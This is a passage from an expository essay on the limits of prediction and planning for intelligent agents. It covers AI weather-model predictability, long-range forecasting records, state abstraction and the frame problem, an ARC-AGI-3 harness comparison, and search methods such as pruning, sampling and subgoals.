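Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), gives more reason for doubt. They kept the starting state fixed and made small corrections to GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, GraphCast's improvement from the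 new starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%.

When Vonich and Hakim allowed a different correction to the model for each day of the forecast, the reduction rose to 87%. Some of that may be overfitting, meaning that the corrections fit one particular stretch of weather rather than fix a real error. They write that this makes them less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on predictability.

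Another objection is that models like GraphCast may misrepresent how small errors grow. In conventional physics-based models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such rapid growth in the AI models they trained on weather records. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast-changing features. A network can learn the average effect of gusts and clouds on large weather systems without tracking individual gusts and clouds, so it avoids the errors they would introduce.

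The test used four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The hourly version reproduced the butterfly effect much more closely, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the hourly version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, which gives its errors more chances to accumulate.

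An experiment on a simplified atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, isolates the cause better. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of identical design on data that varied in completeness. The network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals.

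They also trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time goes forward, so reversing them makes tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet one network reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forwards. The atmosphere it had learned was evidently much smoother than the real one. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from running nine AI weather models for a simulated year. The models that stayed stable tended to remove noise that the researchers added to their inputs.

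A model that smooths away small disturbances cannot show how much they affect the real atmosphere. The slow growth of errors inside GraphCast is therefore weaker evidence that weather can be predicted further ahead. Smoothing does not explain how GraphCast matched real weather for a month, but Vonich and Hakim obtained that match with hindsight. About two weeks is still the best-supported limit for day-to-day forecasts made in advance.

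### What stays predictable

Some things remain predictable even when the details don't. Guinn points out that x in the one-line rule always stays between −2 and 2, and that measuring the start more finely does almost nothing to narrow this range. Guinn presents this as a limit on what extra knowledge can achieve, but it also means that a forecaster with only a rough measurement knows the range a million steps ahead as well as anyone does.

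Averages also remain predictable. Each new x is 1.9 less than the square of the last one, so over a long run the average of x² must exceed the average of x by 1.9. Other quantities never change. Heninger's pinball keeps the same speed forever, so a player who can no longer predict its position after 12 bounces still knows its speed.

Slow changes in the atmosphere can be predicted furthest ahead. In January, a Londoner can say that July will probably be warmer, but not whether it will rain on 10 July. Forecasters call the period between daily forecasts and seasonal averages, from about two weeks to two months ahead, the predictability desert. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *S2S-JEPA* that AI models do badly in this period because they are trained to predict fine details that are already unpredictable. Their model forecasts only the slowly varying components of the weather. It performs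 about as well as the European centre's physics-based ensemble, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes another way to learn the slow patterns. Reliable weather records cover only a few decades, so the researchers had an AI model generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather. They used this data to train a second model to forecast weeks ahead in a single step instead of hundreds. After they adapted the second model to real conditions, its skill was comparable to that of the European centre's long-range system.

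But even averages can become unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways this can happen. In some chaotic systems, the long-run statistics drift unpredictably. Others can settle into one of several patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start. Some regularities can survive even then, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small swirls.

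How far ahead the world can be predicted depends on what the agent needs to know. A couple planning an outdoor wedding a year ahead can't predict whether it will rain that afternoon, but they can use rainfall records to choose a month when rain is less likely.

### Forecasting human affairs

We can't calculate λ for politics or economic development because nobody has an equation for either, so the evidence has to come from old forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed past forecasting exercises and found little evidence in them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, or the information needed to check them was hard to find. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities.

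Some of the forecasts it quotes are precise enough to check. One from 1980 predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Population changes slowly, partly because many of the people alive in 2000 had already been born when the forecast was made, so a single success like this is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

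The psychologist Philip Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chance that certain events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. An event is more likely to happen within a longer period. For example, an event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 5% chance of happening within five years and a 22% chance within 25.

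Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Comparing the two groups is more informative than looking at accuracy alone, because when change is rare, someone who always predicts no change will usually be right. If specialists do better than generalists on the same questions, they probably know something that helps. The nuclear result is therefore evidence that expertise can improve some political forecasts decades ahead, while the border result shows that it doesn't always help, even when change is slow.

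Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* measures how quickly forecasts get worse over 1 to 20 years. It uses eight randomised trials of aid programmes, including cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. The forecasts come from a statistical method rather than human judgement. Researchers use data on other people to learn how early outcomes, such as income after two years, relate to later ones. They then use a trial's early results to predict later outcomes for those who received the programme and those who did not. The difference between the two predictions is the forecast effect, which they can compare with the effect eventually measured in the trial.

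Long-range questions might simply be easier or harder than short-range ones, so the study compares forecasts of the same outcome made from different amounts of data. For example, it compares two forecasts of deworming's effect on income after ten years, one made with two years of data and the other with six.

In this comparison, the average squared error grew by 0.0009 per year, with effects measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of outcomes among people who did not receive the programme). Over 20 years that adds 0.018, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13 standard deviations, while the true effects varied by about 0.23. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031 per year, so the data are also consistent with no growth.

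The errors grew roughly in a straight line, although there was too little data to rule out a curve. A straight line suggests that each year brings new, unrelated surprises, whereas chaos would multiply an existing error. If so, measuring the present more precisely helps little, because the surprises have not happened yet. In these trials, however, the surprises added only a small amount of error over 20 years.

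These forecasts are probably easier than most, because they concern average effects across many people rather than outcomes for individuals, and because researchers may be more likely to follow up on programmes that worked well at first. The results are little evidence of how well anyone can predict wars or inventions.

Rethink Priorities also extends the trend to estimate how much weight such forecasts deserve in the far future. Its model combines the forecast with a starting assumption that a programme has no effect, and gives the forecast less weight as its error grows. On the preferred estimate, the forecast gets half the weight after about 60 years and a tenth after 561. The weight could fall to a tenth after 68 years if the growth in error speeds up over time, or after 13,276 years if it slows down. Twenty years of data are not enough to show which of these is right.

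## Deciding which information matters

An agent can act well without predicting everything. Most of what it could observe makes no difference to its choices. Ignoring those things can shrink a planning problem enormously, but it is hard to know which things to ignore.

### Twenty idle lamps

The walk on squared paper has 441 possible final squares. If 20 lamps around the grid switch on and off by themselves, a full description of the world also has to include which lamps are on, even though they don't block the agent's way or change any prize. As with the 20 coins, the lamps can form 2²⁰ (1,048,576) patterns for every square, so the 441 final states become about 462 million.

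Backward induction slows down by at least the same factor. It needs about 12 billion evaluations instead of 11,480, and each one has to average over all the lamp patterns that might come next. The best route is the same as before.

The remedy is *state abstraction*, which means treating different states as one because their differences don't matter to the decision. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the classic exact test, known as bisimulation. Sort the states into groups. The agent may treat each group as a single state if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

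- r(s, a) = r(t, a), so the action brings the same immediate reward in both states.
- P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every group C, so the action has the same chance of leading into each group from both states.

The two states can lead to different later states, as long as they lead to the same groups with the same odds. On the grid, we can group the states by square and number of moves left, ignoring the lamps. The prize depends only on the square, so all the states in a group have the same rewards. A move north leads one square north whichever lamps are lit, so it takes every state in a group to the same next group. Both conditions hold, and the 462 million final states shrink back to 441 groups. A plan made with the groups is exactly as good as one made with the full states.

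*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that deals with dirty dishes. The agent can group its views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper.

### A lamp that closes the bridge

Now suppose that a river crosses the grid and that the bridge over it is closed when a particular lamp is lit, which is 30% of the time. The agent stands at the bridge with few moves left. It can turn back for a guaranteed prize of 4, or step onto the bridge for a prize of 10 on the far side. If the bridge is closed, the step fails and the agent gets nothing.

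The lit and unlit states no longer belong in one group, because a step east always reaches the far bank when the lamp is unlit and never does when it is lit. An agent that merges the two states can only plan for a 70% chance of 10 points, which is worth 7 on average. That is more than the 4 points for turning back, so it always steps onto the bridge. An agent that watches the lamp turns back when it is lit and averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 points.

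The agent can still ignore the other 19 lamps, so it needs at most twice as many states as on the bare grid. But suppose one of those lamps always lights up one step before the bridge lamp does. It doesn't affect any prize or where the agent can go, but it changes the odds that the bridge will be closed at the next step, so the agent must track it too for the exact test to hold. A detail may matter solely because it helps predict another detail, which may itself matter solely because of a third.

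Outside puzzles, few states are exactly alike. Rosas therefore also limits the damage from merging states that are only similar. The limit involves a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay:

error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error reflects how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error reflects how much the merged states differ in their rewards and in what happens after them. Dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the sum of these errors by 10 when γ = 0.9 and by 100 when γ = 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to the distant future therefore needs a finer description of the present to have the same guarantee.

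Rosas derives a rule of thumb from this. The agent should begin with a crude version of the problem and refine it as soon as the learning error falls below the abstraction error, because more practice on the crude version would then help little. In small test problems, an agent following this rule performed nearly as well as possible while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

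The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that an agent can sometimes safely merge states that fail it, as long as each action has the same long-run value from all of them. Two squares may lead to different parts of the grid, but if a move north is worth 7 from both and every other move is worth 3, the agent loses nothing by treating them alike. However, the agent doesn't know these long-run values in advance, since finding them is the purpose of its planning. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) shows that general-purpose agents can act optimally in a huge range of domains if they have suitable abstractions, which leaves open how they would get them.

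### What the past tells us about the future

While bisimulation starts from rewards, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby start from prediction in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001). They point out that acting takes time, so an observation can help an agent only if it is relevant to conditions at the time of the action. They call the part of past information that is relevant to the future *predictive information* and measure it in bits.

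The measure relies on entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify a record. The information shared by the past and the future is the entropy of the past plus the entropy of the future, minus the entropy of the two together.

If a lamp is on or off at random at each step, like a coin toss, 100 past steps contain 100 bits, 100 future steps contain another 100, and together they contain 200, so the predictive information is 100 + 100 − 200 = 0 bits. If the lamp strictly alternates, one bit specifies the past, the future, or both at once, so the predictive information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

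A lamp that has a 90% chance of staying as it is at each step falls in between. A record of 100 steps contains about 47 bits, but only 0.53 of a bit helps predict the future, because the only useful fact is whether the lamp is on now. The agent could discard the rest of the record and predict just as well.

Bialek and colleagues show that this is typical. As a record gets longer, its total information usually grows in proportion to its length, while its predictive information grows more slowly. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* concludes that the predictive share tends to zero. This holds for any stream that keeps producing surprises, but not for the strictly alternating lamp, which produces none and whose predictive share is 100% however long the record.

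How fast the predictive information grows depends on how much there is to learn. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion binary digits:

- In one chain, a fixed rule linked neighbouring digits. Only the latest digit helped to predict the next, so the predictive information stayed constant.
- In another, the strength of the link changed every 400,000 digits. A longer record gave a better estimate of the current strength, and the predictive information grew with the logarithm of the record's length.
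- In the last, distant digits also influenced each other, so there were many strengths to learn. The predictive information grew faster, as a fixed power of the length.

Predictive information includes details that don't help an agent decide what to do. If each of the 20 idle lamps stays as it is 90% of the time, together they provide 10.6 bits of information about the future, but none of it helps the agent reach a prize. An agent that stored whatever was most predictable could fill a small memory with the states of the lamps.

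### Models that only have to get the values right

An agent can also choose its model of the world by what it will use the model for. In a Bellman equation, the model's only job is to supply the immediate reward and the average value of the states that may follow. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if this calculation comes out the same in both for every policy and function in those sets. (A value function assigns a value to every state.)

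Suppose a gust of wind carries the agent either to a square worth 4 or to a square worth 8, with equal odds. In a simpler model, the gust always carries it to a square between them, worth 6. This model is wrong about every gust but gets the average value right, so an agent that relies on it makes equally good choices. Guinn's definition ranks agents by how well they predict as well as by how well they choose, so the agent with the simpler model would count as less intelligent, although it collects just as many points.

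The simpler model can become inaccurate if the prizes change. If the 8 becomes 20, for example, the true average rises to 12, but the simpler model still gives 6. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) cites a general proof by Grimm and colleagues that only the true model is value equivalent to the real environment for every possible policy and value function. More models qualify as the sets of policies and value functions get smaller. The information an agent can safely ignore therefore depends on the range of purposes it may have to serve.

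Ignoring some information can help a model on a narrow range of tasks. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports earlier work in which models of limited capacity performed better when trained for value equivalence than with the classical approach. Such models can ignore parts of the environment that are unrelated to the task, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

### The frame problem

On the grid, the agent starts with a correct list of what exists and what affects what. Early AI researchers whose programs represented the world in formal logic had to write such lists by hand, and found that the lists never ended. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

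In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, Seager illustrates the frame problem with a telephone call. A program that wants to call someone must be able to infer that dialling a number doesn't change the number. In logic, this doesn't follow unless the programmer states it, in what is called a frame axiom. The programmer must also state that dialling doesn't move the phone or change the colour of the walls. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the program could need nearly 100,000 frame axioms.

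Logicians have since solved this version of the problem, mainly by formalizing the rule that things stay as they are unless something acts on them. STRIPS, the early planning system that Bylander studied, applies this rule by listing the conditions each action changes and assuming that all others stay the same.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a broader problem in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb is about to go off. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon.

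The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room and the bomb explodes. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon but didn't work out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too. Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. So they build R2D1, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

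R2D1 fails because checking that something is irrelevant takes effort, and there is always more to check. Seager quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who saw a paradox in this, since an agent would apparently have to examine everything to know what it can ignore.

Jerry Fodor argued that the rule about things staying the same doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how one describes the world. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching on the refrigerator turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so by this description a trivial action changes almost everything. Nobody wants a robot to track fridgeons, but something has to rule them out. Hayes replied that AI researchers were looking for a notation for writing down knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge was a separate job. Seager thinks this leaves the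 hard part undone, since a machine with general intelligence would have to choose its own categories.

Finding out which details to ignore, the problem of state abstraction, is hard. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest problem that matches a given decision problem to within a chosen margin is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They also found a fast way to decide whether two problems are exactly equivalent. In slides on how programs might discover abstractions, Jong and Stone note that the usual test for an abstraction requires the true model of the environment, and that discovering such structure is harder than learning a policy. An agent that has to make a walk only once may do better to plan it without first working out what to ignore.

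But de Sousa's paradox assumes that the agent starts with everything and crosses things off. It can start with what it wants instead and add things only when they turn out to matter. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an algorithm that simplifies a problem without ever listing all its states. A similar procedure works by hand on the grid with the bridge:

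1. The prize depends on the square, so keep the square.
2. The next square depends on the present square, the move and whether the bridge is closed, so keep the bridge lamp.
3. The bridge lamp depends on the warning lamp one step earlier, so keep the warning lamp.
4. Nothing kept so far depends on anything else, so stop.

The agent spends no effort on the other 18 lamps because its reasoning never reaches them. A robot that began by looking for things that could destroy its battery would consider the bomb long before it considered the walls.

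An agent can also spread the work of identifying relevant information over many decisions. Jong and Stone propose discovering abstractions in easy problems and reusing them in hard ones. In animals, evolution has already done much of this work. An animal that can't see ultraviolet light, for example, doesn't have to decide to ignore it. De Sousa suggested that emotions play a similar role in people, and Seager develops the idea that they direct our attention to what matters quickly and without effort.

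These shortcuts sometimes fail. Seager retells the story of a man who cleaned petrol tankers. He had started filling one with water to force out the flammable vapour. When he came back to check the level, it was too dark to see, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He missed the very easy inference that the flame could ignite the vapour.

Working backwards from a goal also requires a correct description of what affects what. We can write one for the grid in a few lines, but nobody has one for a kitchen, let alone an economy. The frame problem therefore remains for agents that have to discover the description themselves.

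### Relevance without a definition

In 2012 John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards coined the term *relevance realization* for the process by which an agent picks out what matters in its situation. They argued that there can be no general theory of which things are relevant, because relevant things have no property in common. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, compares relevance to fitness in evolution. No feature of the world is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment.

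If that is right, an agent can't look up what is relevant and has to keep adjusting. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards describe this as opponent processing, in which strategies with opposite strengths compete and the agent shifts its effort between them according to how well it is doing. For example, the agent has to balance exploring against using what it already knows, and concentrating on one thing against spreading its attention.

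Suppose the agent on the grid can look at only one lamp per step, and someone occasionally rewires the bridge to a different lamp. If the agent always watches the current bridge lamp, it won't notice when another lamp takes over. If it looks at all 20 in turn, it sees the bridge lamp only once every 20 steps. The best compromise depends on how often the wiring changes, and that rate may vary.

Engineers face the same kind of trade-off when they decide what a self-driving car should brake for, since braking for too much and braking for too little are both dangerous. Seager discusses the experimental Uber car that struck and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in 2018. Its emergency braking had been switched off because it engaged too often without good reason, such as for a plastic bag on the road.

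This account describes the pressures on an agent better than it explains how the agent resolves them. It doesn't specify how far a given success or failure should shift the balance. Algorithms such as R-MAX can strike such balances when someone has already listed the possible states and actions, but how to do it without that list is an open question.

*Relevance Realization as a Solution to the Frame Problem*, a student thesis, treats the theory as something engineers could build. It compares four existing designs for a general AI system, finds that AKIRA and IKON FLUX come closest to the theory, and sketches a new design that combines the best features of all four.

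### Whether a computer could do it

Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization, the process of finding out what is relevant. They write that an algorithm works in a "small world", where a programmer has fixed in advance what can exist and what counts as a solution, while organisms live in a "large world", where nobody can list every feature that might turn out to matter. Rules of thumb don't solve this problem, because an agent has to know what kind of situation it is in before it can pick the right rule. If it searches for the best way to frame its problem, that search needs a frame too, and so on without end. Since organisms do find out what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they must use something more than computation.

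Their own explanation begins with staying alive. A living cell makes the parts that keep it going and dies if it stops, so things can be good or bad for it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison is sorting its surroundings by relevance, using habits that evolved because its ancestors survived. On this view, a machine has nothing at stake and pursues only the goals people give it.

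The endless regress is a weak argument against machines, because it would stop organisms too. The bacterium avoids it by inheriting a sensitivity to sugar, so it never has to search for the right frame. A machine can avoid it in the same way, with responses it acquired in training. Jaeger and colleagues would object that people imposed those responses from outside. Where the goals came from may be an important difference, but it doesn't show that pursuing them takes more than computation.

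The argument from unlistable features has a similar gap. A short program can generate new descriptions forever, so a program doesn't need a list of everything it may come to recognize. Its inputs limit what it can detect, but receptors limit a bacterium in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any sufficiently rich formal system of mathematics leaves some truths unproved. By analogy, a formal theory of relevance might always leave something out. An organism's own sense of relevance might also leave things out, as it did for the man with the lighter.

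They concede that algorithms can mimic relevance realization. This concession matters more than their conclusion for judging Guinn's claim, because Guinn's definition concerns only performance, so a good enough imitation would count as the real thing. But their argument implies that the imitation should fail when a machine meets problems that nobody has framed for it, and researchers can test this.

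Active inference offers a rival explanation of relevance, and its formal versions are computational. In this framework, an agent constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. As Jaeger and colleagues summarize it, the agent gives more weight to inputs it predicts well than to inputs that keep surprising it. It pays particular attention to whatever reduces its errors quickly.

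On the grid, such an agent would learn to discount a lamp that flickers at random. But it would give a high weight to a lamp that strictly alternates, even though that lamp doesn't help it reach a prize. Relevance must therefore depend on the agent's goals as well as on accurate prediction, and Jaeger and colleagues object that the theory takes those goals for granted.

*What active inference still can't do* (2025) disputes a recent claim that active inference has solved the problem of relevance. It argues that neither this account, nor earlier ones, nor any other framework in cognitive science explains how agents pick out what matters, even in situations that seem entirely new. If this is right, nobody can yet explain how people do this, but engineers might still build a machine that does, since they can build systems without fully understanding why they work.

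### What an AI system carries from one move to the next

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 partly tests the ability to decide which information matters. It uses abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the objects do and what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. An AI model plays through a harness, software that passes the model's moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

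OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can matter. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the private reasoning behind each move after the move was made and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had old material summarized instead of deleted, which it calls compaction. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model needed only about a sixth as much output.

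OpenAI was testing its own product with its own settings. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that its official scores exclude such company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize has since started to report both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives scores for OpenAI's newer model on games that are not fully public. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

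| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the gap is at least 35 points at every level. Since the model and the games are the same, most of that gap must come from what the model could carry from one move to the next. The comparison can't separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of compaction, because the Provider Adapter does both.

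In the Standard harness, Astra has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. In the Provider Adapter harness, it keeps more of its earlier thinking, so it has fewer such decisions to make. The higher score may largely reflect the benefit of not having to choose so early, and it doesn't show that Astra selects information better with OpenAI's tools. ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning, so it can't tell which parts helped.

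Astra's visible notes give better evidence of selection. One records the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it is facing and the fact that it is carrying nothing. That is close to a state as a planner would define it, with the rest of the picture left out. (Nobody has tested whether such notes meet the exact conditions for merging states.)

In a separate setup, Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game, it started with a program for finding its way, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. This resembles Rosas's rule of starting with a crude version of the problem and refining it.

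At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, so it also didn't find out what mattered by trying everything.

The results are easy to misuse as a measure of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure to claim that the model saturates the benchmark.

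The results count against any simple version of Jaeger and colleagues' claim that an algorithm can't cope unless somebody has framed the problem for it. Astra worked out the rules and goals of these games without being told them. But the games are still small worlds. ARC Prize itself notes that their mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. They don't test how well a model would select information when chance plays a part and nobody has decided in advance what could matter.

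## Cutting down the search

An agent that ignores everything irrelevant can still have far too many sequences of actions to check. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead (counting each player's turn as one move) means examining about 35ᵈ positions. Solving for d shows how far a given amount of computing reaches:

depth = ln(positions examined) / ln(branching factor)

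An exhaustive search of a million positions reaches 13.8 / 3.56, or about 3.9, moves ahead. Searching a million times as many positions adds only another 3.9 moves. Guinn's argument is based on this pattern.

An agent can also look further ahead by reducing the branching factor. By the formula, doubling the depth with the same amount of computing requires cutting the branching factor from 35 to its square root, about 6. Programs can reduce the branching factor in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption that can fail.

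### Pruning

Suppose White is choosing between two moves and has already worked out that the first leads to a position worth at least 5 points. White then finds that Black has a reply to the second move that holds White to 3. White can stop examining the second move there, because Black's 34 other replies can't raise its value above 3, and the first move is worth more.

Chess programs apply this rule, called alpha-beta pruning, throughout the tree. At best, it halves the exponent in the number of positions examined, because the tree branches fully at only half the levels. To prove that a line of play is good, White needs only one good move at each of White's turns but has to consider every reply at each of Black's. Six moves ahead, an exhaustive search examines 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, final positions, while perfect pruning examines 85,749 and chooses an equally good move.

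The best case requires the program to look at the best moves first. If it always looks at them last, it prunes nothing. Programs therefore guess which moves are best, often using a shallower search, and try those first. The saving depends on how good the guess is.

Many programs go further and discard moves that merely look bad. This shrinks the search much more, but they can miss a brilliant move, such as giving up a queen to force checkmate five moves later.

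Pruning is also less effective for dice rolls than for an opponent's moves. A program can reject a move once it finds one reply that makes the move bad, because the opponent will choose that reply. A bad roll is only one of the possible outcomes, so the program has to average it with the others to judge the move.

Even perfect pruning leaves the logarithm in place. A millionfold increase in computing now adds about 7.8 moves instead of 3.9.

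### Sampling

Chance can make a tree much wider than the agent's own choices do. Suppose an agent has two actions, and after each one the wind drops it on any of a million squares. A tree three steps deep has (2 × 1,000,000)³, or 8 × 10¹⁸, endings. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the agent can choose well after looking at a tiny fraction of them. Their method needs a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. It works as follows:

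1. From the present state, run the simulator C times for each of the k available actions.
2. Do the same from every state that comes back, until the tree is H steps deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Work back up. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of its C samples, and a state is worth as much as its best action.
5. Take the best action at the top, see what happens, and start again from there.

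With C = 100, the tree for the windy squares has (2 × 100)³, or 8 million, endings. The amount of computation, roughly (kC)ᴴ, doesn't depend on the number of states. For the same reason, a poll's accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks, and hardly at all on the size of the country.

However, the horizon H is still in the exponent, so the guarantee requires a huge amount of computation. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward can't exceed 10. By the formulas that Kearns and colleagues give, guaranteeing a result within 1 point of the best policy requires a tree 79 steps deep with about 55 billion samples per action. The number of endings in that tree has more than 870 digits. A far smaller tree may work well in practice, but without the guarantee.

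The agent can shrink the search by taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where each one has less effect on the choice at the top. One version of this reduces the running time to its square root. The agent can also merge branches that reach the same state at the same depth, as backward induction does. If only N states are reachable, the tree then has at most N nodes at each depth.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner with only a simulator faces exponential growth in some problems. Their proof uses a version of the combination lock, a forking tree with a prize at one random ending. Finding the prize takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls to the simulator, where H is the number of steps after which discounting makes a reward too small to matter. If the cutoff is 1% of the reward's original weight, H is about 44 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 458 at 0.99.

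Sampling can also miss rare events. A hundred samples have a 90% chance of missing an outcome that occurs one time in a thousand, which is serious if that outcome is a disaster. The guarantee covers such cases only if C grows with the square of the largest possible total reward.

Finally, sampling reduces only the branching that comes from chance. If every action has only one possible result, as in chess, the sampled tree is the same as the full tree once the program has merged duplicates.

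### Subgoals

If a plan takes 12 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10¹² sequences to check. If the goal splits into four independent subgoals of three steps each, there are only 4 × 10³, or 4,000. The computer scientist Richard Korf analysed this reduction in 1987.

Dividing a plan into subgoals can let its length grow in proportion to the agent's computing power, rather than logarithmically. With ten options at each step, an agent with a thousand times the computing power can check sequences only three steps longer if it treats the plan as a whole. But if it can always divide the work into three-step subgoals, it can plan a thousand times as many of them, so its plan can be a thousand times as long.

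Independence is a strong assumption. *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (Nau, 1993) describes the best-known way it fails, which is when achieving one condition destroys another that the agent will need later. The standard example uses three blocks. Block C stands on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The agent wants A on B and B on C.

If the planner starts with the subgoal of putting A on B, it moves C off A to the table and puts A on B. It then can't lift B without taking A off again. If it starts with the subgoal of putting B on C, A ends up beneath both other blocks, and the planner has to dismantle the tower to reach it. The solution is to begin the first subgoal by moving C to the table, complete the second by putting B on C, and then finish the first by putting A on B.

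Subgoals don't have to be fully independent to be useful. Korf called subgoals serializable if the agent can always achieve them in some order without undoing earlier ones. But some familiar problems have subgoals that aren't serializable. Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube has to break up parts it has already solved.

His remedy was to search for macro-operators, which are fixed sequences of moves that the agent treats as a single move. A sequence may disturb the parts already solved, as long as it restores them by the end. An agent that chooses only between whole sequences never has to backtrack, but it has to find the sequences first.

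Even partial interference between subgoals can make the search much larger. If two of the four subgoals have to be planned together, the number of sequences to search rises from 4,000 to 10⁶ + 2 × 10³, or 1,002,000. If all four do, it is back to 10¹².

Finding a suitable order for the subgoals doesn't guarantee a short solution either. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) shows that some problems with serializable subgoals need exponentially long plans. It also notes that the agent must find the right way to achieve each subgoal, as well as the right order. With the three blocks, putting B onto C is a good first subgoal only if C is on the table when B is placed on it.

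Interactions can also help, and Nau argues that researchers have neglected cases in which achieving one condition makes another easier. For example, someone who plans visits to the bank and the post office separately may drive into town twice instead of once.

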